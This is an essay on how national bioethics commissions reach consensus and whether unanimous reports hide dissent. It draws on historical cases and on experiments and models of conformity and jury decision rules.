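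Trotter's example was health insurance. Two contributors to the same journal issue had suggested that practically everyone in bioethics believed any serious attempt to insure all Americans would be better than the existing system. Trotter replied that libertarians could think of several serious attempts that would make things worse. The two contributors may have been describing most of the people they knew. A commission whose members come from the same few professions can also mistake their agreement for general agreement.

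Moreno replied that bioethicists had succeeded precisely because they kept to cases and policies and did not try to establish a common morality. He agreed that a commission's relationship with the wider public was an important problem, but thought the relationship would always be uncomfortable and open to renegotiation. He remarked that a representative who waits for public opinion to settle before deciding is unlikely to hold office for long.

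### Economizing on moral disagreement

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson proposed a less demanding ideal in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). They argued that citizens who disagree should economize on moral disagreement, which means justifying a policy in the way that rejects as little as possible of what their opponents believe. This doesn't require anyone to give up a conviction or pretend to agree.

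In the example of the dead man's sperm, the members who favour the court test could defend it in two ways. They could argue that a dead man has no interests left to protect, which contradicts the three opponents' main belief. Or they could argue that his wishes matter greatly and that a court can sometimes discover them without a written form. Both support the same recommendation, but the second leaves the two sides disagreeing only about evidence. The three may still vote against the court test, but the commission will have narrowed the disagreement without hiding what remains.

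Gutmann later chaired President Obama's bioethics commission, which met from 2010 to 2016 and published ten reports. Like every national commission before it except the President's Council, it sought consensus. Its first report, on synthetic biology, fits the ideal quite well. Some people wanted a moratorium on the technology, and others wanted scientists to be free to pursue it. The commission addressed both sides' main concerns by recommending "prudent vigilance", under which research would continue while the government watched for risks and reassessed them as the science developed.

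The commission's record is weaker evidence on whether consensus is possible when people disagree more deeply. It investigated 1940s research in Guatemala in which American researchers deliberately exposed people to sexually transmitted diseases, but no member of a modern ethics commission would have defended those experiments. Its other subjects included genome sequencing, neuroscience and Ebola. None of its reports was mainly about abortion, embryo research or assisted dying. Commissions agree most easily when a long public debate has already produced agreement or when a problem is so new that people have not yet taken sides, and several of these subjects were new.

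### Ten signatures as evidence

The last argument is that agreement among a commission's members, like agreement among witnesses, is evidence that they are right. If each member is more often right than wrong and forms her own judgement, they are unlikely to all endorse a mistaken proposal.

A simple calculation shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that ten members judge a proposal independently and that each has a 0.6 probability of being right. If the proposal is right, each endorses it with probability 0.6. If it is wrong, each endorses it by mistake with probability 0.4. One sincere endorsement is therefore 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the proposal is right. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. For ten independent endorsements, the ratios multiply:

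(0.6/0.4)¹⁰ = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

A reader who first thought the proposal equally likely to be right or wrong should now be about 98% confident that it is right, even though each member's judgment is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Now suppose that members who privately disagree sign anyway nine times out of ten. If the proposal is right, a member signs with probability 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.96. If it is wrong, she signs with probability 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.94. Her signature is almost as likely in either case, and ten signatures give:

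(0.96/0.94)¹⁰ ≈ 1.2

The reader's confidence should rise only from 50% to about 55%. The evidence weakens quickly even at lower rates of acquiescence:

| Private dissenters who sign anyway | Likelihood ratio of ten signatures | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 98% |
| One in four | 11 | 92% |
| Half | 3.8 | 79% |
| Three in four | 1.8 | 64% |
| Nine in ten | 1.2 | 55% |

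A sincere vote of seven to three would give a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁴, or about 5, because three of the endorsements cancel the three objections, leaving four. So a sincere split can be better evidence for a proposal than a unanimous report from a commission where half the doubters sign.

An open dissent also counts for more where dissent is rare. When nine in ten private dissenters sign, each signature multiplies the odds in favour of the proposal by only about 1.02, but each refusal divides them by 1.5. Nine signatures and one refusal together multiply the odds by about 0.8, so a reader should be slightly less confident in the proposal after a nine-to-one vote in its favour than before.

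The rates in the table are illustrative. Laboratory experiments have found that people sometimes go along with a group they believe is wrong, but nobody knows how often members of ethics commissions do so. The model still gives one reason for suspicion. If ten members judged independently with an accuracy of 0.6 and signed only proposals they agreed with, they would all endorse a correct proposal about once in 165 attempts. The Austrian commission, which is larger, has passed the vast majority of its opinions unanimously. Its members must therefore be much more accurate, or influence each other, or sign despite their doubts, or rewrite their proposals until everyone can accept them. Several of these are probably true.

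Independence is the least realistic assumption. Commissioners read the same briefing papers, hear the same witnesses and spend months talking to each other. If nine of them copy the chair's view, the ten signatures provide only as much evidence as one, and the likelihood ratio is 1.5.

Defenders of consensus can reasonably reply that discussion can make members more accurate as well as less independent. Suppose it raises each member's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 but makes the ten of them equivalent to only three independent judges. Their sincere agreement then has a likelihood ratio of (0.8/0.2)³ = 64, slightly higher than before the discussion. The improvement depends on members raising their doubts as they talk, because that is how the others discover their mistakes. The Loop likewise suggests that a committee may need internal dissent to find the best answer when the facts are uncertain.

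The model also assumes that moral questions have right answers and that commissioners are better than chance at finding them. If their accuracy were 0.4, their unanimous support would be strong evidence against the proposal. People who don't believe in moral truth can still apply the calculation to the factual parts of a question, such as whether adult cells could replace embryos in research. They could also take "right" to mean that no one can reasonably reject the proposal, which is Benjamin's test. Commissioners might well be good at judging that, but only if they include some of the people most likely to object.

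## How the search for agreement can hide disagreement

Critics of consensus reports often accuse commissions of suppressing dissent. The accusation is hard to assess unless "suppressing" has a definite meaning. Here is one that records can confirm or refute. A commission suppresses a view if:

- some members hold the view, or a substantial share of the public does;
- someone reading the report could not tell that anybody holds it; and
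- its absence has some other cause than that its holders changed their minds after hearing the arguments.

The three commissioners who wanted to ban the use of a dead man's sperm without his written consent signed the report with the other nine members, although it recommends a court test instead. If the three came to believe that the court test was right, the commission suppressed nothing. If they still wanted a ban but settled for a year's wait, and the report explains this, they made an open compromise. If the report leaves that bargain out, the commission suppressed their view, even though all twelve members were content with the result. The commission also suppressed their view if the three simply gave up.

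A commission can suppress disagreement in this sense without acting in bad faith, and doing so is not always wrong. No report has room for every opinion, so anyone applying the test to public opinion should decide in advance what counts as a "substantial share", perhaps a tenth of the population. Otherwise a critic can always find a view that the report left out.

Members may keep disagreement to themselves during meetings, for example because of what the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink. A view can also disappear because of who chooses the members, who sets the questions, how general the wording is and who writes the draft.

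### Choosing members who already agree

The easiest way for a government to avoid dissent on a commission is to appoint nobody who is likely to dissent. If 30% of citizens oppose a practice, the chance that twelve commissioners picked at random would include no opponents is about 1.4% (0.7¹²). If only 10% oppose it, the chance is about 28% (0.9¹²), so the absence of opponents is weak evidence that the government excluded them. Governments do not pick commissioners at random, and experts may hold different views because they know more. But if no commissioner shares the view of nearly a third of the country, the government should be able to explain why.

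A former chair of Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research, told a House of Commons committee that nobody could do the job who was "fundamentally opposed to the activities that we regulate" (Braun, Herrmann and colleagues, 2010, *Ethical Reflection Must Always be Measured*). This is reasonable for a regulator, because a member who would refuse every licence cannot help decide which clinics deserve one. It would be much less reasonable for a commission advising on whether embryo research should be legal at all, such as the Warnock Committee, whose members included opponents of the research.

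Braun and her colleagues also found a less obvious filter. In over thirty interviews with members of ethics bodies in Germany, France and Britain, many thought the most important qualification was the ability to discuss things moderately. One British interviewee called it "clubbability". The French national committee has to include a Catholic, a Protestant, a Jew, a Muslim and an atheist, which should guarantee some variety, but one of its members said nobody there claimed to have the truth. A Catholic who thinks it is simply true that destroying embryos is wrong might not fit in.

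Choosing courteous people need not exclude any position, because a courteous person can hold an uncompromising view. But it does exclude some positions if the people making the appointments consider an uncompromising view discourteous in itself. British bodies reserve at least half their places for people who are not doctors or scientists, but this does little to prevent such exclusion, since lay members can be just as easy to get along with.

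### The Nuffield Council

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is an obvious place to look for this kind of selection, because it is a private body with a reputation to protect. Its chair at the time, Jonathan Montgomery, described its work to President Obama's bioethics commission in *Public Bioethics and the Virtues of National Ethics Committees* (2016). He called the council "for most purposes an aspect of the 'establishment'". Two of its three funders, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, also pay for the kinds of research it examines. Montgomery considered independence central to the council's authority, and acknowledged that without it the council could be accused of giving false assurance about scientific advances.

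Montgomery thought a national ethics committee must start with an open mind but reach a conclusion, because otherwise it is hard to show what it adds to policymaking. The council says it hears all voices, tests them for coherence and rationality, and develops a position that fits the best evidence. He believed that respecting the public sometimes means telling people they are wrong. Another member, speaking to Braun and colleagues, described the council's advice more modestly as a list of issues that researchers have to think about when they set up a study.

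None of this proves that the council recruits people who will agree. The remark about clubbability came from an unnamed member of a British body, which may not have been the Nuffield Council. In July 2007, four of the council's eighteen members were trained moral philosophers, and philosophers often disagree with each other. Recruitment plausibly accounts for some of the council's agreement, as it probably does on most commissions, but the claim needs evidence about who was considered for membership and why some were passed over. Montgomery conceded that the council was less open than the American commission he was addressing, so outsiders may find such evidence hard to get.

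### Engelhardt's charge

H. Tristram Engelhardt, the libertarian bioethicist who thought citizens could be "moral strangers", made the broader accusation that the whole bioethics profession, in effect, manufactures its consensus. As Moreno presents the argument, doctors lost the authority to settle their own ethical questions, and bioethicists took their place as moral experts, hoping to reveal one common secular morality behind everyone's views. On this view, no such morality exists, so the bioethicists' apparent agreement hides real moral differences and sometimes a political agenda. Engelhardt supported this with Marx's claim that the ruling ideas of a period express its dominant material relationships.

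Moreno accepted much of the history and agreed that people should watch for hidden agendas, but he denied that bioethicists were trying to establish a common morality. He also thought that all practical morality has a political side, and that people who study a question carefully can usually tell when someone is passing off a political agenda as a moral argument. He and Engelhardt were, after all, able to discuss an alleged example. Finally, Moreno objected that if material conditions determine everyone's ideas, as the Marxian argument holds, it is unclear how Engelhardt escaped them.

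This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can see through a false consensus, but it is less reassuring about any particular commission. Engelhardt could expose what he saw as a hidden agenda because a journal published him next to his opponents. A minister who receives a unanimous report from a commission without a critic like him has no such dissent to read. The accusation may therefore be true of some reports even if it is false of bioethics in general, so the test has to be applied to each report separately.

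### Leaving divisive questions off the agenda

A commission can reach agreement by not asking the question that would divide it. In *Ethics as a tool of value denial in the EU's governance*, Littoz-Monnet describes how this may have happened with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to promote the technology and avoid protests like those that had blocked genetically modified food. Green politicians and environmental groups wanted new regulations for nanoparticles, and Friends of the Earth proposed keeping products containing them off the market until scientists had studied their safety.

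The president of the European Commission asked his standing ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics, for an opinion on the medical uses of nanotechnology. The group meets in private and rarely publishes a dissent. Its 2007 opinion treated safety as a technical matter for cost-benefit analysis, and recommended proper risk assessment and better tests but no new regulatory structures. It discussed informed consent and human enhancement separately, as ethical issues. An official in the Commission's research department agreed, telling Littoz-Monnet that safety "is not about ethics".

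It was strange for the group to classify safety as a technical matter, since it is surely a moral question whether companies may sell a product with unknown risks to people who have not agreed to bear them. By classifying safety this way, the group avoided the issue on which critics of the European Commission were most likely to disagree with it.

It is less clear that the group suppressed a view in the sense defined above. Littoz-Monnet describes the opposition as moderate and confined to Green politicians and a few organisations, and does not report that any member of the group wanted a moratorium. But few members of the public could have had an opinion, because companies put nanoparticles into toothpaste and sun cream without much public debate. The test is weak here because it counts the views people hold and misses those they would have formed if someone had asked the question.

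German politicians narrowed the debate about genetic technology more openly in the 1980s. After a bitter public argument about whether to use nuclear power at all, the government wanted this debate to be about how to go ahead, according to a member of a parliamentary commission on the technology whom Braun and colleagues interviewed. The researchers conclude that ethics bodies generally leave no room for asking whether a technology should go ahead at all. This goes too far, since the Warnock Committee considered whether to permit embryo research and recommended a criminal ban after 14 days. But a commission asked only how to proceed can easily reach a unanimous answer, because people who object to the technology itself have no chance to say so.

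### From a right to an obligation

Members who cannot agree on a definite statement may agree on a vaguer one. The European Union's expert group on AI, for example, replaced the "red lines" in its draft guidelines with milder language. The best-known case in bioethics is *Securing Access to Health Care* (1983), a report by the President's Commission.

Congress had told the commission to study the ethical implications of differences in the availability of health services. The Surgeon General estimated in 1982 that 18 to 25 million Americans, or 8 to 11% of the population, had no health insurance. The commission began planning its study in 1980 and heard from doctors, patients and philosophers. It discussed drafts at four meetings in 1982 and approved the report by ten votes to one on 14 December.

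An earlier presidential commission had concluded in 1952 that access to the means of health "is a basic human right". The new commissioners quoted this, but wrote that their own conclusions were "better expressed in terms of 'ethical obligations'". In their view, society has an ethical obligation to ensure equitable access to health care for everyone. They meant that all citizens should be able to get an adequate level of care without excessive burdens, such as ruinous bills or very long journeys.

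The choice of the word "obligation" matters because some obligations give nobody a right. If you lend a friend £50, she has an obligation to repay you and you have a right to demand the money. She may also have an obligation to give to charity, but no particular charity can demand £50 from her. An uninsured patient who hears that society has an obligation to provide access to care does not know whether she has a right to demand it.

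The staff, who had wanted to call health care a right, were not alone in disliking the change. In *Ethics, Politics, and Access to Health Care* (1984), Ronald Bayer complained that the language of rights had been lost. John Arras's *Retreat from the Right to Health Care* (1984), in the same issue of the Cardozo Law Review, echoed this complaint. Benjamin quotes Arras as calling the change "a significant retrenchment of our public commitment to provide health care for the needy".

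Baruch Brody proposed that the commission show the disagreement by setting out rival theories of justice and letting the public choose among them. This would not have satisfied Bayer, who wanted the commission to take a side, because a commission that only listed theories would not have told the poor that they had a right to anything.

### The best defence of the wording

The commissioners had a reason to avoid the word "right" besides getting everyone to sign. They observed that people who argue for a right to health care often mean a right to all care that would help, to everything other patients get, or even to everything a patient wants. No country can afford this, and the President's Commission feared that such demands would discredit the idea of a moral obligation to people without care. It instead proposed an adequate level of care as the minimum everyone should have.

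The obligation was also substantive. The commissioners gave the federal government ultimate responsibility where markets, charities and the states fell short. They thought richer people should pay a greater share of the cost, and they rejected as morally unacceptable any cost-cutting that would worsen existing inequities. Someone who opposed all redistribution could not have signed this. Merely declaring a right might have left open who had to pay and how much care it covered.

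"Adequate" is arguably the vaguest word in the report. The commissioners explained that the adequate level would depend on the effectiveness of care, the resources available and society's other priorities, and could change with them. Someone who wanted generous care for everyone and someone who wanted only a basic minimum could both accept this standard. Bayer and Arras concentrated on the loss of the word "right", but a right to adequate care would have left the same disagreement unresolved.

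Brody's complaint also needs some qualification. The commission had asked five philosophers to study the subject, including Norman Daniels and David Gauthier, who hold very different theories of justice. It published their papers in a separate volume, so readers who wanted more philosophy could find it. But few members of Congress were likely to read the appendix, and the commissioners did not ask the public to choose between the theories, as Brody had wanted them to.

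By the test above, the commission did not suppress the idea of a right to health care. Readers of the report's opening summary learn that an earlier commission endorsed such a right and that this one preferred other language, but not how strongly the staff had favoured the right or whether any commissioner agreed with them. The report is more informative about some other disagreements. John Moran objected in footnotes to the use of anecdotes and questioned the evidence of racial disparities. Thomas Ballantine published a dissent, and the chair, Morris Abram, replied to it.

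### Who controls the draft

Commissioners usually have other jobs, and the staff write most of the text. This gives the staff and the chair considerable influence, because to change a paragraph, a member has to notice the problem, propose something better and persuade the others to reopen the question. Objecting is particularly awkward late in the process, when everyone else thinks the report is finished.

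Allen Buchanan later told the President's Council on Bioethics that he had been the principal staff author of the access report. He and Dan Brock were on the commission's staff and also belonged to its panel of philosophers. If the staff had controlled the report, it would presumably have declared a right to health care. They had to give way on this question because the executive director, Alexander Capron, and most of the commissioners opposed them.

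They may have had more influence over matters that the commissioners cared less about. The ten commissioners who voted for the report in December approved it "subject to specified corrections", so someone had to make the changes after the vote. This is normal, and the corrections may all have been trivial. But a member who has already voted for a text has little chance to object if a later change weakens a passage she insisted on.

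A commission can still hide disagreement when it does not seek consensus. Whoever drafts a report that sets out several positions decides how much space to give each one and how well to argue for it. Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist on the President's Council on Bioethics, complained about how its reports presented the science, although the council had no duty to seek consensus.

### A committee that admitted it could not agree

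A group can also seek agreement for a long time without hiding its disagreements. Ruth Macklin, for example, described a hospital committee that could not agree on transfusions for pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses. As Benjamin recounts, some members thought a pregnant Witness should have the same right to control her body as any other adult Witness. Some of the doctors regarded the fetus as a second patient and could not in good conscience accept her refusal of a transfusion she needed to survive.

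The committee reversed its position numerous times in two years. Its members reluctantly chose to list the competing principles and leave the decision to the patient and her doctor. Both sides might have signed a vague policy telling staff to "respect the patient while giving due weight to the fetus", but doctors could not have used it to decide what to do.

Keeping both views visible in the result meant that neither was suppressed, but it did not make the committee neutral. A pregnant Jehovah's Witness whose doctor shares her view will probably avoid the transfusion, while another woman in the same hospital may have to argue with a doctor who regards the fetus as a second patient. A committee can honestly declare that there is no agreement and still leave the most vulnerable person to deal with the consequences.

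Macklin's committee had an advantage over many national commissions because doctors could carry on treating patients while it argued. When a minister is waiting for a commission's advice, its members have less time to change their minds. But the example shows that searching for agreement need not hide disagreement if members are free to report that they could not agree.

### Which records would show suppression

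A final report rarely contains enough evidence to apply the test, because it leaves out the disagreement an investigator needs to find. Other records can help, though most also have an innocent explanation.

| Record | What would suggest suppression | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment files | Officials rejected a qualified candidate because of her views. | She had a conflict of interest. |
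| Minutes | A member raised an objection that nobody answered, and it never came up again. | Someone answered it outside the meeting. |
| Drafts | A position vanished between two versions. | Its supporters had changed their minds. |
| Votes | A close straw vote came shortly before a unanimous report. | New evidence arrived between the two. |
| Resignations | A member left and complained that the report omitted her view. | She disliked the chair, or had lost the argument. |

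Drafts and minutes are most useful together, because a draft can show when a sentence was removed and the minutes or letters from that week may show why. Interviews can fill gaps, but people have some reason to remember their views as consistent with their decision to sign the report or resign.

The archive of Georgetown University's Bioethics Research Library has drafts of the commission's reports and some memoranda and letters, all open to readers. One file, *DRAFTS Securing Access to Health Care, Chapter IV, January 1983*, dates from the month after the vote, so a researcher could compare it with the printed chapter of the access report to see what changed. Earlier drafts might show whether the word "right" was ever in the text, and the letters might show whether any commissioner wanted to keep it.

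The researcher would also need to know who was serving at each stage. The President's Commission's *Summing Up* (1983) shows that the sociologist Renée Fox left in February 1982, the month George Dunlop joined. Ballantine, who wrote the dissent, arrived only in August, after all the hearings and two of the four meetings on the draft. He may have dissented because he had missed the evidence that persuaded the others, or because he had spent less time getting used to their conclusions. A change in membership can also make a view disappear without anyone being persuaded, so it would help to know what Fox thought about a right to health care.

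Records can also provide evidence that a commission's agreement was real. Bernard Lo, whose advice Benjamin passes on, recommended that chairs ask members directly for their doubts or appoint someone to argue against the majority. If the minutes show that a chair did this, and that opponents made their case and then explained why they had changed their minds, the unanimous report probably hides very little disagreement.

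## What experiments show about decision rules and dissent

Minutes and drafts may show when a commissioner stopped objecting, but they rarely show what she thought afterwards. Experimenters, however, can set a question with an obvious answer, or ask people for their opinions in private, and then see what happens to those answers in a group.

### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch described the best-known experiments of this kind in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see, but all the students except one were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others answer before he spoke.

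Asch tested 123 students this way, and they agreed with the false majority in 36.8% of their answers. People judging the lines without this pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never gave in, while some gave in nearly every time.

Asch interviewed all the students afterwards. Some of those who yielded had decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others acquiesced, even though they suspected that the majority were following the first speaker like sheep. Some students came to believe the majority but still reported what they saw, because they thought it was their duty. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often he had done so, which is a reason to be careful with commissioners' recollections of why they signed.

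Students made more errors as the number of opponents rose to three, but further opponents added little. The error rate was 3.6% with one opponent, 13.6% with two, 31.8% with three, and 31.2% with fifteen. When one other person in the room gave the correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority.

A dissenter reduced the students' errors even when he was wrong himself. In one version the majority chose a line that was somewhat wrong, and a lone dissenter chose one that was worse. The students' errors fell to 9%, although nobody else had given the correct answer. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter a less bad one, errors fell by only about a third, and most of those that remained were moderate, like the dissenter's. So a commissioner with an extreme view may be useful to colleagues who reject it. In the earlier example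 of the dead man's sperm, the one member who would leave everything to the partner might make it easier for the three opponents to speak by showing that disagreement is allowed.

Losing an ally undid most of the benefit of having one. In another version of the experiment, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. While he answered correctly, 18 of 27 students never went along with the majority. Once he changed sides, the students gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less if he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean. A chair who persuades one of three dissenting commissioners to sign may therefore get the other two to sign as well, without answering their objections.

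### From lines to political opinions

Asch's result has held up well. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. Most of these used male American students, but a more recent study of 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina found an error rate of 35%. In the paper's own experiment, 210 students at the University of Bern each sat with five actors, who gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds. The error rate was 33%. About half the students earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25%.

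The evidence on rewards larger than a franc is mixed. In an experiment on eyewitness identification that Franzen and Mader review, Baron and colleagues offered $20 to the most accurate participants. The offer roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The study had only 90 participants, so this may be a fluke, but it makes sense, because someone who badly wants to be right about a difficult question has good reason to consider what others think. Commissions deal almost entirely with difficult questions that their members want to get right.

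The Bern students also answered five political questions with no correct answer. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students said yes if the actors had all said yes, and 29% said yes if the actors had all said no. On whether citizens should have more liberties, the figures were 81% and 33%. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

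This figure can be read as the share of people who give in when they disagree with the group. Suppose 60% of students privately want stronger unions, and a share *c* of those who disagree with the group go along with it. The share of students saying yes is then 0.6 − 0.6*c* if the group says no and 0.6 + 0.4*c* if it says yes. The difference is *c*, whatever the private split. On this reading, 38% of the students who disagreed with the group hid their disagreement or changed their minds on the spot. If commissioners who privately disagreed signed at that rate, the likelihood ratio of ten signatures in the earlier calculation would fall from 58 to about 6.

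Commissioners may well sign less often. The students were strangers to each other, the questions were mild, and many had probably never thought about the power of the employers' association. Franzen and Mader doubted whether the result would apply to questions closer to people's identity. A commissioner who has opposed embryo research all her life will not change her answer because five people spoke first. But commissions also decide dozens of smaller points that most members have no view on when they arrive, and on those she may be as easy to sway as the students were.

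### Groupthink and Lo's remedies

Asch's students had no reason to care about the group, but Irving Janis studied groups whose members liked and respected each other. In 1972 he used the term "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close group want unanimity so much that they stop assessing alternatives realistically. His best-known example was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers approved with little open opposition.

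Janis's theory of groupthink became far more popular than the evidence justified. He worked mainly from decisions he knew had ended badly, which made it easy to find faults in the meetings that preceded them. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) tested the theory against historians' accounts of government decisions. They found that a group's closeness did not predict the symptoms Janis had described, but that faults in its structure and procedures, such as a leader who pushes for a preferred answer, did.

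This is encouraging for commissions, because procedures are easier to change than friendships. It also suggests that favoring courteous, "clubbable" members is less dangerous than having a chair who announces the answer at the first meeting. "Groupthink" is still a useful description, but applying it to a unanimous commission does not explain why the members agreed.

Bernard Lo applied Janis's warning to hospital ethics committees in 1987. According to Benjamin, Lo thought that pressure to agree could lead a committee to avoid controversial issues, underestimate risks, ignore the views of unpopular or powerless people, and fail to seek more information. He asked chairs to invite doubts or appoint someone to argue against the majority. He also advised committees to look for inventive ways to settle disputes and to check second-hand information, because a committee might hear that a patient's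 family wants treatment to stop when only one brother has said so.

Asch's experiments support the advice about inviting doubts, since one open objection makes the next one easier. They give less clear support for appointing a critic. Asch's dissenters were acting too, but the students did not know it. When everyone knows that the chair asked a member to argue against the majority, nobody learns that a colleague really disagrees, and a silent opponent may feel as alone as before. It would be better to find out who has doubts and ask one of them to make the case against the majority.

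Secret ballots give only limited protection against group pressure. In an early study by Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader summarise, people answered anonymously after learning what the others had supposedly said. Of those under this pressure, 58% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of people who answered on their own. The groups were small, at 50 and 40 people, but the gap is large. A ballot is probably more informative if the chair holds it before the discussion.

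### Mock juries and real ones

Juries are the closest thing to an ethics commission that researchers have studied in large numbers. They have about a dozen members, deliberate, and in many courts must be unanimous. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial to 69 twelve-person mock juries drawn from Massachusetts jury pools. Some juries had to be unanimous, some needed ten votes and some needed eight.

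The decision rule affected the juries' discussions more than their verdicts. Juries that had to be unanimous deliberated for well over two hours on average, nearly twice as long as those that needed only eight votes, and went through the evidence more thoroughly. Juries that could decide by majority tended to vote early and argue for verdicts, and they usually stopped soon after reaching the required number of votes. People in small minorities spoke less on these juries, presumably because the others did not need their votes.

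This evidence suggests that requiring unanimity encourages disagreement during the discussion, but jurors may still disagree with the verdict they return. *A Jury of One* uses a survey of about 3,500 jurors in four large city courts, who reported their own opinions and preferred verdicts after their trials. More than a third would have reached a different verdict from their jury's if they had decided alone.

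That is a lot of private dissent behind unanimous verdicts. Comparing it with Asch's figure understates it, because Asch measured how often people gave in when they disagreed with the group, whereas this is a share of all jurors, including those who agreed with the verdict. Some of the dissent has explanations other than acquiescence. A jury with several charges to consider can strike a bargain, and a juror may think that the law required a verdict she would not have chosen. A few may have changed their minds after the verdict. Still, unanimous verdicts often lack the private support of all twelve jurors.

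### When voting against your own evidence makes sense

The jurors in that survey may have given in because they were tired or embarrassed. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that a unanimity rule can lead even perfectly rational jurors to vote against their own judgment. A jury of three is enough to illustrate the argument.

Suppose the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each of the three jurors has one private clue, which points to the correct verdict 70% of the time. They all consider convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad. They cannot talk to each other, and the court convicts only if all three vote to convict. One juror, Anna, has a clue that points to innocence.

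1. Anna first assumes that the other two will vote as their clues suggest.
2. If either of them votes to acquit, the defendant goes free whatever she does. Her vote matters only if both vote to convict.
3. If both vote to convict, both have clues that point to guilt. Together with hers, that makes two clues for guilt and one for innocence.
4. One clue on each side cancels out, which leaves one clue for guilt. The defendant is therefore guilty with a probability of 70%.
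5. Anna should vote to convict, although her own clue points to innocence.

The other jurors can reason in the same way. But if everybody always voted to convict, the votes would contain no information, and Anna should trust her clue again. The jurors reach an equilibrium when each juror with a clue pointing to innocence votes to convict about 31% of the time, because Anna then has nothing to gain by changing how she votes.

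The same calculation for larger juries gives these results:

| Jurors | Votes needed to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 6 | 6 | 19% | 48% |
| 6 | 4 | 7% | 26% |
| 12 | 12 | 21% | 48% |
| 12 | 7 | 4% | 12% |

In this model, the unanimity rule protects the innocent only in the smallest jury, although people usually defend it on those grounds. With twelve jurors, a unanimous jury convicts five times as many innocent people as one that needs seven votes, and acquits four times as many guilty ones. Adding jurors makes a unanimous jury more likely to convict an innocent person, because each juror has more reason to think that her clue must be the misleading one if everybody else is voting to convict.

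Under a unanimity rule, a commissioner may reason that her refusal to sign matters only if all her colleagues are willing to sign, and that if eleven sensible people are willing, perhaps she has missed something. This is humility rather than cowardice, but it makes her signature poor evidence of her independent judgment, because she signed expecting the others to. The reasoning is much weaker when her colleagues have different values than when they disagree with her about facts.

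### Testing the model

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) describes a laboratory test of the theory with groups of three and six. Groups needed either a majority or a unanimous vote for the equivalent of a conviction, and only some could deliberate before voting. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted to convict when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the model predicts.

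But contrary to the model's prediction, wrongful convictions were less common under unanimity than under majority rule. The experimenters could explain both findings, at least for groups that did not deliberate, with a version of the theory in which people sometimes choose badly. Under unanimity, a six-person jury cannot convict if even one member votes to acquit by mistake or out of stubbornness. The original model leaves out this protection for the innocent because it assumes that jurors calculate perfectly.

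The model also leaves out mistrials. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's basic version, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, but in many real courts a jury must also be unanimous to acquit, and the prosecution can usually try again if the jury is divided. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either mistrials or communication among jurors to the model. In each case, jurors do best to vote honestly under some general conditions, and the unanimity rule then produces fewer errors than any other. A commission that fails to agree is closer to a hung jury than to an acquittal, because the minister can appoint another commission or decide without one.

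*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) reports the experiments most relevant to commissions, because participants could talk to each other. It compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups with shared interests and in groups with conflicting ones. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different decisions, in the direction theory predicts. With discussion, the differences became much smaller, and groups made better use of their information under every rule. Participants mostly spoke to the whole group and shared what they knew.

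If this holds for commissions, the choice between majority voting and unanimity may matter less than whether members talk openly. But it is far from certain that it does. Participants in *Goeree and Yariv*'s experiments risked nothing by telling eight strangers the colour of a ball, their conflicts were about money, and they didn't have to see each other again. A member who tells a commission that they think abortion is murder may risk a good deal.

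*Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* reports an experiment in which members with publicly known, differing preferences could each send one message before voting. Most participants told the truth and followed the majority of the announced information. A more sophisticated minority lied consistently, and commissions tend to recruit people who are good at strategy.

Theorists disagree about which rule gives people more reason to talk. Timothy Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, by contrast, models a committee that keeps gathering information until enough members are ready to vote. In the model, rules closer to unanimity led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule was more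 vulnerable to impatient members, since seven members of a twelve-person commission could end the discussion. These results fit what Hastie, Penrod and Pennington saw in their mock juries.

### Who speaks, and how far views move

A decision rule can affect members unequally. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five and varied the number of women and the decision rule. Each group discussed how a society should distribute income and chose a principle, so unlike the jury experiments, this one involved a moral question with no agreed answer.

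In most mixed groups, women spoke less than men. When women were few and the group decided by majority, they took much less than an equal share of the conversation. This gap disappeared under a unanimity rule, probably because the men could not reach a decision without the women's agreement. When women outnumbered men, however, majority rule served women better, and unanimity strengthened the few men.

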